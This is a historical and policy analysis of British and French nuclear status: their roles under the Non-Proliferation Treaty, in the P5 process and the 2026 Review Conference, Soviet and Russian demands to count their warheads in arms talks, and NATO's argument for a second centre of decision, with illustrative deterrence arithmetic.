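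Bukovansky and colleagues treat this division of duties as a bargain. Most states consented to a privilege for five and expected restraint and eventual disarmament in return. These expectations predated the treaty, since the UN General Assembly had asked in 1965 for an acceptable balance of responsibilities between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. On this view, the five hold their rank conditionally, and other governments are entitled to judge whether they meet the conditions.

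A realist could answer that the five already had the bomb and merely recorded that fact in the treaty. The cut-off date fits that account well. A realist would find it harder to explain why the five keep justifying themselves to countries that have no means of disarming them.

The privilege was originally temporary. Article X provided that after twenty-five years the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty, and on 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The non-nuclear states thereby gave up their best opportunity to make the privilege depend on progress towards disarmament. In return they got a stronger review process, under the slogan "permanence with accountability", as BASIC's *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT* (2026) recounts. The parties hold a review conference about every five years, with preparatory meetings in between, and by custom adopt a final document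 only if nobody objects.

### Britain the founder, France the latecomer

Britain signed the treaty on the first day and is one of its three depositaries, with the United States and Russia. Depositaries do mostly clerical work, such as storing ratifications, circulating proposed amendments and calling a conference if a third of the parties ask for one. But the treaty could not come into force until all three had ratified it, whereas it did not need France's consent. British ministers still use this history. In February 2026, a Foreign Office minister reminded Parliament that Britain was an original signatory (Doughty, 2026).

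The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to a note to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) in an American law journal. The IAEA's published record shows that France and India abstained. French officials objected that the treaty would restrict other countries without disarming the superpowers, but they promised to behave as if France had signed. France joined in August 1992, a few months after China.

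France lost very little by staying out of the treaty. The treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state covered France whether or not it joined, so for twenty-four years it had the recognised rank and none of the treaty's duties. India, which abstained on the same day, did not receive that rank.

Britain's role as a founder of the treaty has brought it an extra burden. In 1995 Britain and the other two depositaries sponsored a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, where Israel has nuclear weapons and remains outside the treaty. Dee (2025), in *Nuclear responsibilities and the NPT*, studied a 2025 treaty meeting and found that Arab governments and Iran still hold the sponsors specially responsible for the lack of progress. At that meeting, the United Arab Emirates complained that some countries had put no pressure on Israel. France did not sponsor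 the resolution, so it escapes this criticism.

### The objections of India and other outsiders

India took part in the negotiations and wanted the nuclear powers to stop adding to their arsenals while other states renounced nuclear weapons. Instead, the draft placed immediate duties, subject to inspection, on states without nuclear weapons and required the nuclear powers only to promise to negotiate. It also gave the permanent rank of nuclear-weapon state to China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb two years later. After India's 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister that December, called the system "nuclear apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs*. Pakistan has generally tied its position to India's, and Israel does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons.

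The treaty's cutoff date was arbitrary in the sense that nothing about a state's conduct depended on it. But a later or movable date would have rewarded every country that tested a bomb in time, encouraging the spread of weapons that the treaty was meant to stop. Countries without the bomb also benefit when their neighbours cannot build one, which helps explain why so many accepted unequal terms.

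The complaint about unequal duties is harder to answer. John Gower, a former British official who worked on nuclear policy in the Ministry of Defence, concedes most of it. In BASIC's *Hubris, Hypocrisy or Hedge?*, he writes that the treaty is hypocritical "at its heart". It calls for an end to nuclear weapons but lets five states keep theirs in return for an unenforceable promise. He thinks the nuclear powers would not have signed on any other terms. That explains why governments accepted the inequality in 1968, but it is a weaker argument for keeping it indefinitely.

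India has since gained some of the benefits without the rank. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports exempted it from their ban on civil nuclear trade with states that refuse full inspection. Britain and France supported the exemption. The exemption allowed India to buy reactors and fuel but did not change the definition of a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX, so Britain and France could improve relations with India without sharing their status.

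### The ban treaty of 2017

Many states inside the treaty have also lost faith in the five nuclear-weapon states. *The Potential of the P5 Process*, by Countryman (2025), a former American assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, attributes the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to this loss of faith. Governments adopted the new treaty in 2017, and it came into force in 2021. It prohibits its members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and it exempts no class of states. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined.

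Supporters regard the ban as a way of carrying out Article VI. *United Kingdom*, an entry in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's survey of how countries measure up to the ban, calls on Britain to negotiate in good faith, as Article VI requires, and to join the ban urgently. It recommends that Britain at least welcome the ban in the meantime as a useful addition to existing agreements.

The British government replies that deterrence is still necessary in an unpredictable world and that the ban weakens the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dee and Kienzle (2023) cite this position in *Between role adaptation and contestation*, their study of Britain's nuclear status after it left the European Union. France rejects the ban on much the same grounds. The first argument is a judgment about security that the ban's supporters do not share. The second is weaker, since no state has left the Non-Proliferation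 Treaty in favour of the ban. However, the ban does weaken the political standing of Britain and France, because under its rules a small arsenal is no more acceptable than a large one.

### How Britain and France claim to be responsible

Since neither Britain nor France intends to disarm soon, each argues that it is a better custodian of nuclear weapons than the others. A British government paper of 2006 described the country as a "responsible steward", and ministers point out that it has the smallest stockpile of the five nuclear-weapon states and only one type of delivery system. In 2007 the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said Britain would be a "disarmament laboratory". British scientists worked with Norway to study how inspectors from a non-nuclear country could confirm that a warhead had been dismantled without learning how to make one.

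These efforts earned Britain some credit with non-nuclear states, many of which saw it as a "forward leaning" nuclear power, according to a 2009 paper from NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute. *The disarmament laboratory* (2019), from the Finnish institute FIIA, asked whether Britain had become a laboratory for disarmament or only for disarmament diplomacy. Verification research is useful whoever disarms, but it does not commit Britain to giving up any warheads.

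Britain also brought the five nuclear-weapon states together for a conference in London on 3 and 4 September 2009, which its defence secretary had proposed in February 2008, according to the documents in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026). Regular meetings followed and became known as the P5 process. Hoell (2019) explains that these meetings were meant to persuade other states that the five took their obligations seriously, and to build enough confidence among the five for later disarmament.

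The process lets Britain and France help set the agenda regardless of the size of their arsenals, because the chair rotates and decisions need the agreement of all five. China led work on a glossary of nuclear terms, and France led work on a common format for national reports, which the five adopted in 2013. In their January 2022 joint statement on avoiding war, the five affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Countryman notes that each had insisted on adding text that diluted this sentence.

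Some non-nuclear states complained that the five were forming a cartel to preserve their monopoly, though Countryman says most welcomed the effort. The meetings have accustomed the five to consulting one another but have not led to negotiated cuts. Sahil Shah, in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), argues that the meetings were meant only for consultation. That is a fair defence of the process, but it also limits the credit Britain can claim for starting it.

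French governments rely more on a principle called strict sufficiency, under which France keeps no more weapons than its own deterrent requires and does not try to match anyone else's. They point out that France has dismantled its land-based missiles, closed its Pacific test site and stopped producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. In 2008 President Sarkozy announced a limit of fewer than 300 warheads.

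France's argument does not depend on having the smallest arsenal or expecting to abolish it. The argument's weakness is that the French government alone decides what is sufficient, so the principle that supported a limit of 300 warheads could also accommodate the increase President Macron announced in March 2026.

### Britain's higher ceiling

Britain's claims became hardest to defend in March 2021. Since 2010 its governments had planned to lower the limit on the warhead stockpile from 225 to 180 by the mid-2020s. The UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* abandoned the plan because of "the evolving security environment" and set a limit of 260. It also ended the publication of operational figures.

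Britain's new ceiling was 44 per cent above the planned one and 16 per cent above the existing one. The Federation of American Scientists' *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* (2021) called Britain the first Western nuclear power to increase its stockpile since the Cold War. But the government had announced only that the stockpile could grow, and the latest outside estimate of its size is no higher than the old ceiling.

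*UK to Increase Cap on Nuclear Warhead Stockpile* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reports that Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, criticized Britain's decision, saying that anyone who does not want arsenals to grow cannot expand their own. The UN secretary-general's spokesman said the decision was contrary to Article VI, but explained the next day that he was not giving a legal opinion. The British prime minister's spokesman replied that the treaty "doesn't require us to reduce the number of warheads" and that 260 was a ceiling, not a target.

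The British reply is a defensible reading of Article VI, which requires negotiation and sets no numbers. But it was a poor defence of Britain's reputation, which had rested on doing more than the text required. The government seems to have recognised this. In a letter to the anti-nuclear group Trident Ploughshares, published as *Reply from HM Gov to TP letter about the Integrated Defence Review* (2021), it said it regretted the change and stressed again that Britain had the smallest stockpile of the five nuclear-weapon states.

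Until that month, Gower had thought Britain deserved the title of "least hypocritical" nuclear power. He believes officials mainly wanted a reserve against growing risks, and the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, had pointed to Russian missile defences. Gower is more critical of the secrecy, because adversaries will now have to assume the worst. He also objects to a less noticed change to Britain's promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the treaty. The promise is part of what those states get in return for their restraint, but Britain reserved the right to reconsider it if cyberattacks or other new technologies could do comparable harm.

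Dee and Kienzle see the review as part of a longer shift that began in 2015, when the government started to put more emphasis on deterrence in the national interest. They find that leaving the European Union had little direct effect. The 2021 review described Britain as a "nuclear-armed power with global reach", which sounds more like the older claim to be a great power.

In November 2020 Sarah Price, who headed the government's arms control centre, said Britain no longer called itself a "responsible nuclear weapon state" and would instead speak of taking its responsibilities seriously. A project funded by the Foreign Office had recommended the change because non-nuclear states disliked nuclear powers calling themselves responsible. Dee and Kienzle add a more cynical possibility, that the government wanted to deflect accusations of irresponsibility before the review came out.

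### What governments meant by responsibility in 2025

Dee's study of the preparatory meeting in New York, held from 28 April to 9 May 2025, gives the fullest picture of how governments use this language. She attended the meeting and searched the written statements, working papers and national reports for "responsible", "irresponsible" and related words, including their French and Spanish equivalents. Where a government had submitted no text, she used recordings. She found 330 mentions and sorted them by what the speaker was doing:

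| Use of the word | Example from the meeting |
|---|---|
| Holding someone to account | The Baltic states asked China to act responsibly and explain its nuclear expansion |
| Stating a duty | Non-nuclear states reminded the five of their obligations under Article VI |
| Describing oneself | France called itself a "responsible" and even an "exemplary" nuclear-weapon state |
| Describing how something is done | Croatia defended NATO's nuclear arrangements as "responsible deterrence" |

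Britain called itself a "responsible nuclear nation" and Russia an "irresponsible" nuclear-weapon state. Nearly all of the 34 uses of "irresponsible" at the meeting referred to Russian nuclear threats. Russia answered that its warnings followed the ordinary logic of deterrence. That argument is awkward for Britain and France because their own deterrents also rely on threats.

Governments disagreed about which states had which special responsibilities. In Dee's lists, Britain's national report acknowledges special responsibilities to reduce the risk of nuclear conflict, to be more transparent and to uphold the treaty, all of which a nuclear power can do while keeping its weapons. The governments that called disarmament itself a special responsibility of the five nuclear-weapon states were Iran, Sweden, Ireland and others. France, again siding with the European Union, placed that responsibility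 on the United States and Russia, as did China.

Dee concludes that this language increasingly feeds "blame games". One diplomat told her that nuclear responsibilities were "our greatest bugbear". She recommends that governments stop arguing over who is responsible and discuss what their responsibilities are. Her count cannot show whether the speakers were sincere or changed anyone's mind, and it misses statements about duty that avoid the word. She also wrote the paper for a workshop hosted by the British Foreign Office and suggests in it that Britain could be a natural leader of the new approach, so the study is partly a contribution to the British diplomacy it describes.

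### The 2026 Review Conference

Britain took the chair of the P5 process in September 2025, with the review conference due in April 2026. Countryman had urged Britain to hold nine or ten meetings a year and to bring back senior officials. Britain had held two meetings by the time of its national report in February 2026. Shah attributes some of this caution to Western reluctance to resume normal business with Russia during the war in Ukraine.

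At a parliamentary forum in March, the researcher Alice Spilman said Britain's priorities would probably include protecting its position as a nuclear-weapon state, according to a summary by British Pugwash (2026), the British branch of a scientists' disarmament movement. The minister's opening speech, *This Treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace*, was consistent with that. Doughty affirmed Britain's commitment to Article VI, called deterrence "the bedrock of UK security" and promised to work towards disarmament "when the security circumstances allow", a condition Britain would judge for itself.

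The 2026 NPT Review Conference ran from 27 April to 22 May and ended without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) identifies a sentence about Iran as a major reason. The United States insisted on stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward. Britain's ambassador told a later forum, summarised by British Pugwash, that Britain had been ready to support the text.

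The drafting of the section on disarmament reveals more about how other states regard Britain and France than the quarrel over Iran does. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their public disputes, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the deletions between the first draft and the last, but does not attribute each one to particular states. They included criticism of countries that expand or modernise their arsenals, language on never using nuclear weapons first, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely.

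The five did not get everything they wanted. Most states rejected American attempts to remove support for the treaty banning nuclear tests. The final draft would also have required a structured, in-person discussion of the nuclear-weapon states' national reports at the next conference. The United States, with Japan's support, tried to save the section on the review process as a separate decision, but Russia and China objected and the proposal failed.

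Afterwards Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said the nuclear-weapon states should have shown more flexibility, given how much the others had shown. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, warned the five against assuming that other countries would keep their promises if the nuclear powers neglected their own. The next review conference is in 2031. France is due to follow Britain as chair of the P5 process, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

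## Whether British and French weapons count in superpower arms talks

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated nearly all the limits on nuclear weapons between themselves. Britain joined the talks on nuclear testing, but neither it nor France joined the talks on missiles. The Soviet Union still tried several times to have their weapons counted on the American side, and Russia is making the same demand in 2026.

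### The test-ban treaty of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all but underground tests, began as an agreement between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, whose ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016). De Gaulle refused to sign. France did not yet have a hydrogen bomb, and he saw little value in a ban that left the superpowers' arsenals untouched.

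Macmillan had wanted a much stronger treaty. In 1959 he urged Eisenhower to accept some risk for a ban on all tests, including those underground. Waldegrave, a British minister writing for the treaty's twenty-fifth anniversary, recalls in *The Partial Test-Ban Treaty* that for Macmillan's government the partial ban represented "the failure of larger hopes".

The main obstacle was inspection. Underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. On 16 March 1963 Macmillan wrote to Kennedy reviewing the test-ban negotiations. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises his case that the two sides had made considerable progress. The Soviet Union had accepted inspections in principle and offered three a year, while the United States had come down to seven. The two sides never closed that gap,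 and in the summer the negotiators settled for a treaty that left out underground tests and needed no inspections.

Macmillan probably had more influence on whether and when the talks took place than on what the treaty contained. He kept pressing when negotiations were stuck, and the joint approach to Moscow in 1963 followed soon after his letter. Harold Evans, his press secretary, later gave him much of the credit for coaxing the Americans, arguing with Khrushchev and starting the joint approach, and many other commentators have also called his role crucial. But he could not persuade the Americans to accept fewer inspections. In Moscow, the American envoy, Averell Harriman, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, did most of the bargaining, while Lord Hailsham, who represented Britain, had a minor part. The Cuban missile crisis had also given Kennedy and Khrushchev their own reasons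 to want an agreement.

Britain also had a military interest in a ban. According to Walker, Sir William Penney, Britain's leading weapons scientist, thought that developing a defence against ballistic missiles would require nuclear tests, so a ban would make an already daunting task harder. This would benefit every country with nuclear missiles, especially those with few.

The test-ban talks are the clearest case of Britain getting a seat because it had nuclear weapons. When the talks opened in Geneva in 1958, only three countries had tested such weapons, and a ban that left out any one of them would have meant little. The later missile talks were about the size of arsenals, and Britain's was small enough to ignore.

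### The Soviet claim of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in 1969 and agreed in May 1972 to a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) allowed the United States up to 44 modern missile submarines with 710 launchers, and the Soviet Union up to 62 with 950.

Nine days before the signing, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, formally stated that the Soviet Union would accept 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies together. The Americans then had 41 submarines with 656 launchers. That left 9 submarines and 144 launchers, exactly enough for Britain's four submarines and the five that France had or planned, at sixteen missiles each. Semenov said that if the allies added to the submarines they had in service or under construction, the Soviet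 Union would claim the right to add the same number.

Gerard Smith, the American negotiator, replied on 24 May that the United States did not accept the validity of these considerations. He and Semenov repeated their positions on 26 May, the day Nixon and Brezhnev signed. The dispute did not prevent an agreement because the Soviet Union already had higher limits for submarines, which Semenov could describe as partial compensation even if Smith denied it.

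Britain and France kept their submarines without making any concession, but they had no say in the negotiations, in which Moscow sought compensation for those submarines. Two years later the American and Soviet leaders agreed the outline of another treaty at Vladivostok, again leaving other countries' forces out. The British government welcomed it and followed the talks through consultations in NATO.

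### The missile talks of 1981–87

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. NATO responded in 1979 by deciding to base 572 American missiles in Europe, while offering to negotiate. Talks on these intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) opened in Geneva in November 1981. President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which he would cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union gave up its own.

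According to *The Euromissile crisis*, from the European history archive CVCE, negotiators had hardly mentioned British and French forces in earlier talks, but the idea of a separate nuclear balance in Europe brought those forces into the discussion. Sherr writes that the Soviet Union now classed them as European theatre weapons, comparable to its own land-based intermediate-range missiles. In 1972 Semenov had set the same kind of allied submarine against Soviet strategic submarines. The category changed with the subject of the talks, but Moscow still wanted something in return for allied weapons.

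Moscow wanted to count 162 missiles:

| Missiles | Number |
|---|---|
| British Polaris missiles on submarines | 64 |
| French missiles on submarines | 80 |
| French missiles on land, in Provence | 18 |
| Total | 162 |

In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep no more missiles in Europe than Britain and France had if the Americans deployed none. In October 1983 he lowered the limit to about 140 SS-20s. Moscow said their roughly 420 warheads would equal the British and French total.

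Britain and France replied that the talks concerned American and Soviet missiles and that neither country had agreed to let Washington bargain over its forces. They regarded those forces as a last resort for their own survival. West Germany and other allies without nuclear weapons could not rely on British and French forces as they relied on American missiles, so counting those forces as a substitute would have left these allies less protected. Francis Pym, the British foreign secretary, called one of Andropov's revised offers "a very modest move", according to Time's *Diplomacy*. President Mitterrand said he would "remain deaf" to the Soviet demand.

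France could make this argument more consistently than Britain. It kept its missiles outside alliance plans, whereas Britain had assigned its Polaris force to NATO at Nassau. A Soviet planner could reasonably argue that missiles aimed under NATO plans belonged in a NATO total. Both countries were also preparing to put more warheads on their submarines, Britain with Trident and France with a new six-warhead missile, so the total Moscow wanted counted was likely to grow.

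The Soviet Union was prepared to set aside its demand to count British and French weapons when it might gain something bigger. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* describes a meeting in Geneva's Botanic Garden in November 1983 between the negotiators Yuli Kvitsinsky and Paul Nitze. Kvitsinsky said Moscow would accept equal reductions of 572 if Washington proposed them, and would leave out the British and French forces for the time being. That would have left the United States with no intermediate-range missiles in Europe, while the Soviet Union kept some. Nitze doubted that his government would present a Soviet idea as its own. The Soviet delegation walked out later that month, as the first American missiles arrived.

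Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the demand to count British and French weapons when he met Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986. The treaty they signed on 8 December 1987 abolished what Reagan called "an entire class of U.S. and Soviet nuclear missiles" (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*). Brookings (2016) puts the number destroyed at 2,692 within three years of the treaty's entry into force. Britain's missiles were all on submarines, so a ban on land-based missiles would not have affected them. The 18 French missiles in Provence had a range within the banned class and were exempt only because France was not a party to the treaty. France chose to retire them in the 1990s.

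### Influence and exemption

Britain helped shape the Western position in 1981 but did not get the one it wanted. Barton, in *The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies*, finds that Britain was central to the allied debate over when to start talks and what to propose, but had deep misgivings about the position it went on to support. He attributes its prominence to its status as a nuclear power and its plans to host American cruise missiles. West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands had also agreed to host missiles, which gave them a say even though they had no nuclear weapons of their own.

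The Reykjavik summit showed how little British interests could matter when the superpowers negotiated alone. Without consulting Thatcher, Reagan proposed to eliminate all ballistic missiles within ten years, which would have ended production of the Trident missiles that Britain was buying. The summit failed for other reasons, and in November Thatcher went to Camp David, where Reagan confirmed that he would supply Trident and agreed with her on more limited priorities for arms control. She did influence him, but she was using that influence to protect a nuclear force that was itself supposed to give Britain a say.

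West Germany owned 72 shorter-range Pershing IA missiles, but their warheads belonged to the United States. Moscow insisted that these missiles be eliminated too, and in August 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to dismantle them once the INF treaty had been carried out. Kohl could have refused, but the warheads were not his and he was under pressure from both superpowers. Mitterrand and Thatcher faced much less pressure over weapons that they controlled. In the INF talks, the main advantage Britain and France got from having nuclear weapons was that they could keep those weapons out of the agreement. There is less evidence that having them let the two countries decide what the superpowers did with their own arsenals.

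### Why an equal cut is not equal

Russia argues that British and French weapons should count because a warhead that lands on Moscow does the same damage whether the United States, Britain or France fired it, and all three belong to an alliance that Russia regards as hostile. If Russia and the United States agreed on equal numbers of warheads, NATO as a whole would have more.

British and French governments answer that their forces are already close to the minimum that can deter, so they cannot give up the same share as a superpower. The effect depends on the rule that the negotiators choose:

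| Rule | State with 200 warheads | State with 5,000 warheads |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 200 | 5,000 |
| Both cut by 50 per cent | 100 | 2,500 |
| Both scrap 100 warheads | 100 | 4,900 |
| Neither may have more than 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

The 50 per cent cut keeps the ratio at 25 to 1, and the larger state gives up 2,400 more warheads than the smaller one. It looks generous. But a small nuclear power aims only to deter its opponent, not to match it. If *N* is the number of warheads, *r* the share that would reach their targets and *M* the number that must arrive to deter, the largest cut the state can afford is:

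1 − M / (r × N)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one warhead in five would arrive and that 30 must arrive to deter. Each state would then need 150 warheads, so a state with 200 could cut only 25 per cent of its arsenal, while a state with 5,000 could cut 97 per cent. Halving both arsenals would leave the smaller state with 20 arriving warheads, too few to deter, and the larger state with 500. Submarines make the problem worse, since a country that cut its fleet from four boats to two could not keep one at sea all the time.

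This is a good argument against equal percentage cuts, but it does not rule out a ceiling. A limit at their present numbers would not require Britain and France to give up any weapons immediately, and Semenov's statement of 1972 amounted to such a limit. However, they could no longer add weapons to compensate if better Soviet or Russian defences lowered *r* in the formula. Each government also sets its own minimum, so an opponent cannot know that it will stay the same.

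The United States has its own reason to object to counting British and French weapons. If Russia and NATO were each limited to 1,500 warheads, 500 British and French warheads would leave the United States with 1,000. Britain and France would not have to scrap anything, but the United States would face a lower limit because of weapons whose use it can neither order nor prevent.

### Their conditions for joining

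Britain and France have never permanently ruled out taking part in arms control. In September 1983 Mitterrand told the UN General Assembly that France would consider it on three conditions. The superpowers had to reduce the gap between their arsenals and everyone else's, the countries of Europe had to correct the imbalance in conventional forces, and the race in defences against missiles and submarines had to stop. Thatcher's government said it would review its position if the American and Soviet arsenals fell very substantially and Soviet defences did not improve significantly.

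Later statements were less precise. In 2007 Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, said Britain would willingly include its 1 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons in negotiations when that would be useful. Arbatov, Acton and Dvorkin (2014), in *Prospects of Engaging the United Kingdom and France in Nuclear Arms Control*, doubt that she meant negotiations for either of the next two treaties. They add that some French officials privately saw no role for France in any treaty short of complete abolition, which those officials thought unachievable.

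Joining the talks is often made conditional on the United States and Russia first cutting their arsenals to levels comparable with the smaller ones. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, considered this unrealistic because he thought the two might go down to about 1,000 strategic warheads at most. His colleague Alexei Arbatov concluded that even at that level Russia would have no urgent military need to include Britain and France. His judgment counts against Moscow's official position, but British and French weapons would matter more after such cuts than he suggests. The two countries have about 400 deployed warheads, which is roughly a quarter of the 1,550 allowed to each side under the last American–Russian treaty but would be two-fifths of a limit of 1,000. Deeper superpower cuts would make these weapons harder for Russia to ignore, so the cuts that Britain and France want to see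 before joining are the ones Russia is least likely to make without them.

Dvorkin suggested that, as a first step, Britain and France promise not to enlarge their arsenals and regularly report their numbers. Both have since done the opposite, Britain in 2021 and France in March 2026. When Macron announced the French increase, he said that future talks might cover nuclear forces "on an equitable basis". *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds it unclear whether he meant talks that included the United States and China or only European talks. Macron also wants European countries to develop long-range conventional missiles, partly to give them something to bargain with.

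### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It did not limit British or French weapons, and one of its articles let the United States keep supplying Trident missiles to Britain. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Cook (2026) reports in *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump* that American officials did not want to extend the treaty and insisted that any replacement include China.

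Russia wants to include Britain and France as well. In September 2026 the ambassador Grigory Berdennikov called a format of three nuclear powers wholly insufficient for discussing arms control, according to Lenta.ru's *В России назвали условие для обсуждения контроля над вооружениями* (2026). Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was more flexible on 20 October. RIA Novosti's *Песков ответил на вопрос о диалоге России и США по стратстабильности* (2026) quotes him saying that it was for Russia to talk to the Americans, but that the two could not disregard the British and French forces.

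A month later, on 19 November, Putin met Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, China, without Britain or France, and the three agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they repeated the five nuclear-weapon states' 2022 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war. Their declaration contained no cuts and no timetable for negotiations (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026), so Britain and France did not miss a negotiation about weapon numbers. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has less reason than the other two to accept limits because its arsenal is so much smaller.

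Britain and France may have more reason to worry about how the three leaders described themselves. According to Xinhua's *Trump stresses responsibility of U.S., China, Russia for world peace, stability* (2026), Trump said the three countries had a special responsibility for peace as nuclear powers. Xi called them the main victors of the Second World War, a description that once helped justify the British and French seats on the Security Council. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, played down the meeting, while the political scientist Bertrand Badie saw it as a symptom of Europe's deeper marginalisation, according to RTL's *Une diplomatie de la communication et de l'affichage* (2026). France is poorly placed to object to Trump's wording, because it has supported statements that place the main responsibility for disarmament on the countries with the largest arsenals.

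Russia has maintained its demand since the summit. On 4 December the senator Alexei Meshkov, a former ambassador to France, called it fair and said that any new reductions should count the West's forces together. Aleshin (2026), in *В Совете Федерации указали на рост ядерных арсеналов Франции и Британии*, also reports his claim that the British and French arsenals grew while Russia and the United States were cutting theirs. This is wrong for most of the period since the Cold War, when France cut its arsenal from more than 540 warheads to about 290, although both countries have now allowed for increases. Under Meshkov's method, Russia could count British and French warheads toward the American total and negotiate only with Washington.

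## Britain and France as separate nuclear decision-makers in Europe

Russia wants to count British and French warheads as part of one Western arsenal. NATO values them partly because London and Paris can each decide to use nuclear weapons without waiting for Washington. Strategists call an allied government with this power a second centre of decision.

### Why a second decision-maker might help

During the Cold War, the United States promised to defend its European allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, a policy called extended deterrence. De Gaulle doubted this promise once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, and Soviet leaders might have doubted it too. Britain and France were closer to the likely fighting and would have feared for their own survival sooner than the United States. Even a Soviet leader who was sure of American restraint would still have had to worry that Britain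 or France might use their own nuclear weapons.

Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, was an early champion of the argument for a second centre of nuclear decision-making in the alliance. Labour had mocked the independent deterrent in opposition, and the argument gave Harold Wilson's government a reason to keep Polaris as a service to the alliance. But Healey also wrote in his memoirs that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, while Europeans needed 95 per cent to feel safe. If he was right, the alliance hardly needed a second centre to prevent an attack, and its main use would have been to reassure allies. British weapons probably did little to reassure West Germans, who had no control over them.

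NATO's members accepted part of the argument in the Ottawa Declaration of June 1974, which described the British and French forces as "capable of playing a deterrent role of their own" and as strengthening the whole alliance's deterrence. The wording suited France, which had left the integrated command in 1966, because it acknowledged the French contribution to deterrence without placing French weapons under NATO command.

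In 1980 Francis Pym, Margaret Thatcher's defence secretary, publicly justified buying Trident mainly on the grounds that it would keep Britain as a second centre of nuclear decision-making. His ministry said in its paper on the decision that it had full confidence in the Americans, but that a future Soviet leadership might not, and might expect the United States to waver at the critical moment. This was a tactful way to defend an independent force, because Britain could plan for American hesitation while attributing the doubt to the Soviet Union.

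NATO first adopted the language of separate centres at its Warsaw summit in 2016, when, as Hoell notes, it credited them with "complicating the calculations of potential adversaries". He identifies two ways they do this. Britain or France might strike if the United States or NATO hesitated, and an enemy that destroyed one ally's nuclear forces would still face retaliation from another. In a hypothetical case, an attacker with an 80 per cent chance of destroying each of two forces would have a 64 per cent chance of destroying both, if the two attempts were independent.

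### What the arithmetic depends on

The first benefit can be worked out in the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the American and British governments would each have a 30 per cent chance of retaliating after an attack on West Germany. The attacker escapes only if both hold back. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one retaliates is:

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51

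A second government raises the attacker's risk of retaliation from 30 to 51 per cent, even though neither government is more willing to retaliate than before. If France also has a 30 per cent chance of retaliating, the risk rises to about 66 per cent.

Real governments would not choose independently. They would be responding to the same attack, probably with much the same intelligence, and they would be talking to each other. A British prime minister considering whether to fire alone would know that the American president had just decided not to. A more general version of the sum allows for this:

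P = a + (1 − a) × b

*P* is the chance that at least one government retaliates, *a* is the chance that the United States retaliates, and *b* is the chance that Britain retaliates if the United States does not. The percentages in the table are invented.

| Invented case | a | b | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Britain decides independently | 30% | 30% | 51% |
| Britain usually follows Washington | 30% | 10% | 37% |
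| Britain usually follows, and the United States leaves more to Britain | 20% | 10% | 28% |

In the last row, the alliance is slightly worse off than with no British force. A second centre of decision therefore helps only if it adds more risk for the attacker than it removes by weakening the American commitment. American officials have worried about this less than Europeans have.

The calculation also assumes that any retaliation is equally frightening, although an American strike could do far more damage than a British one. The same arithmetic also applies to mistakes. If each of two governments had a 1 per cent chance of firing because of a false alarm in a crisis, the chance that at least one did so would be almost 2 per cent.

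### McNamara's objections and Kissinger's reply

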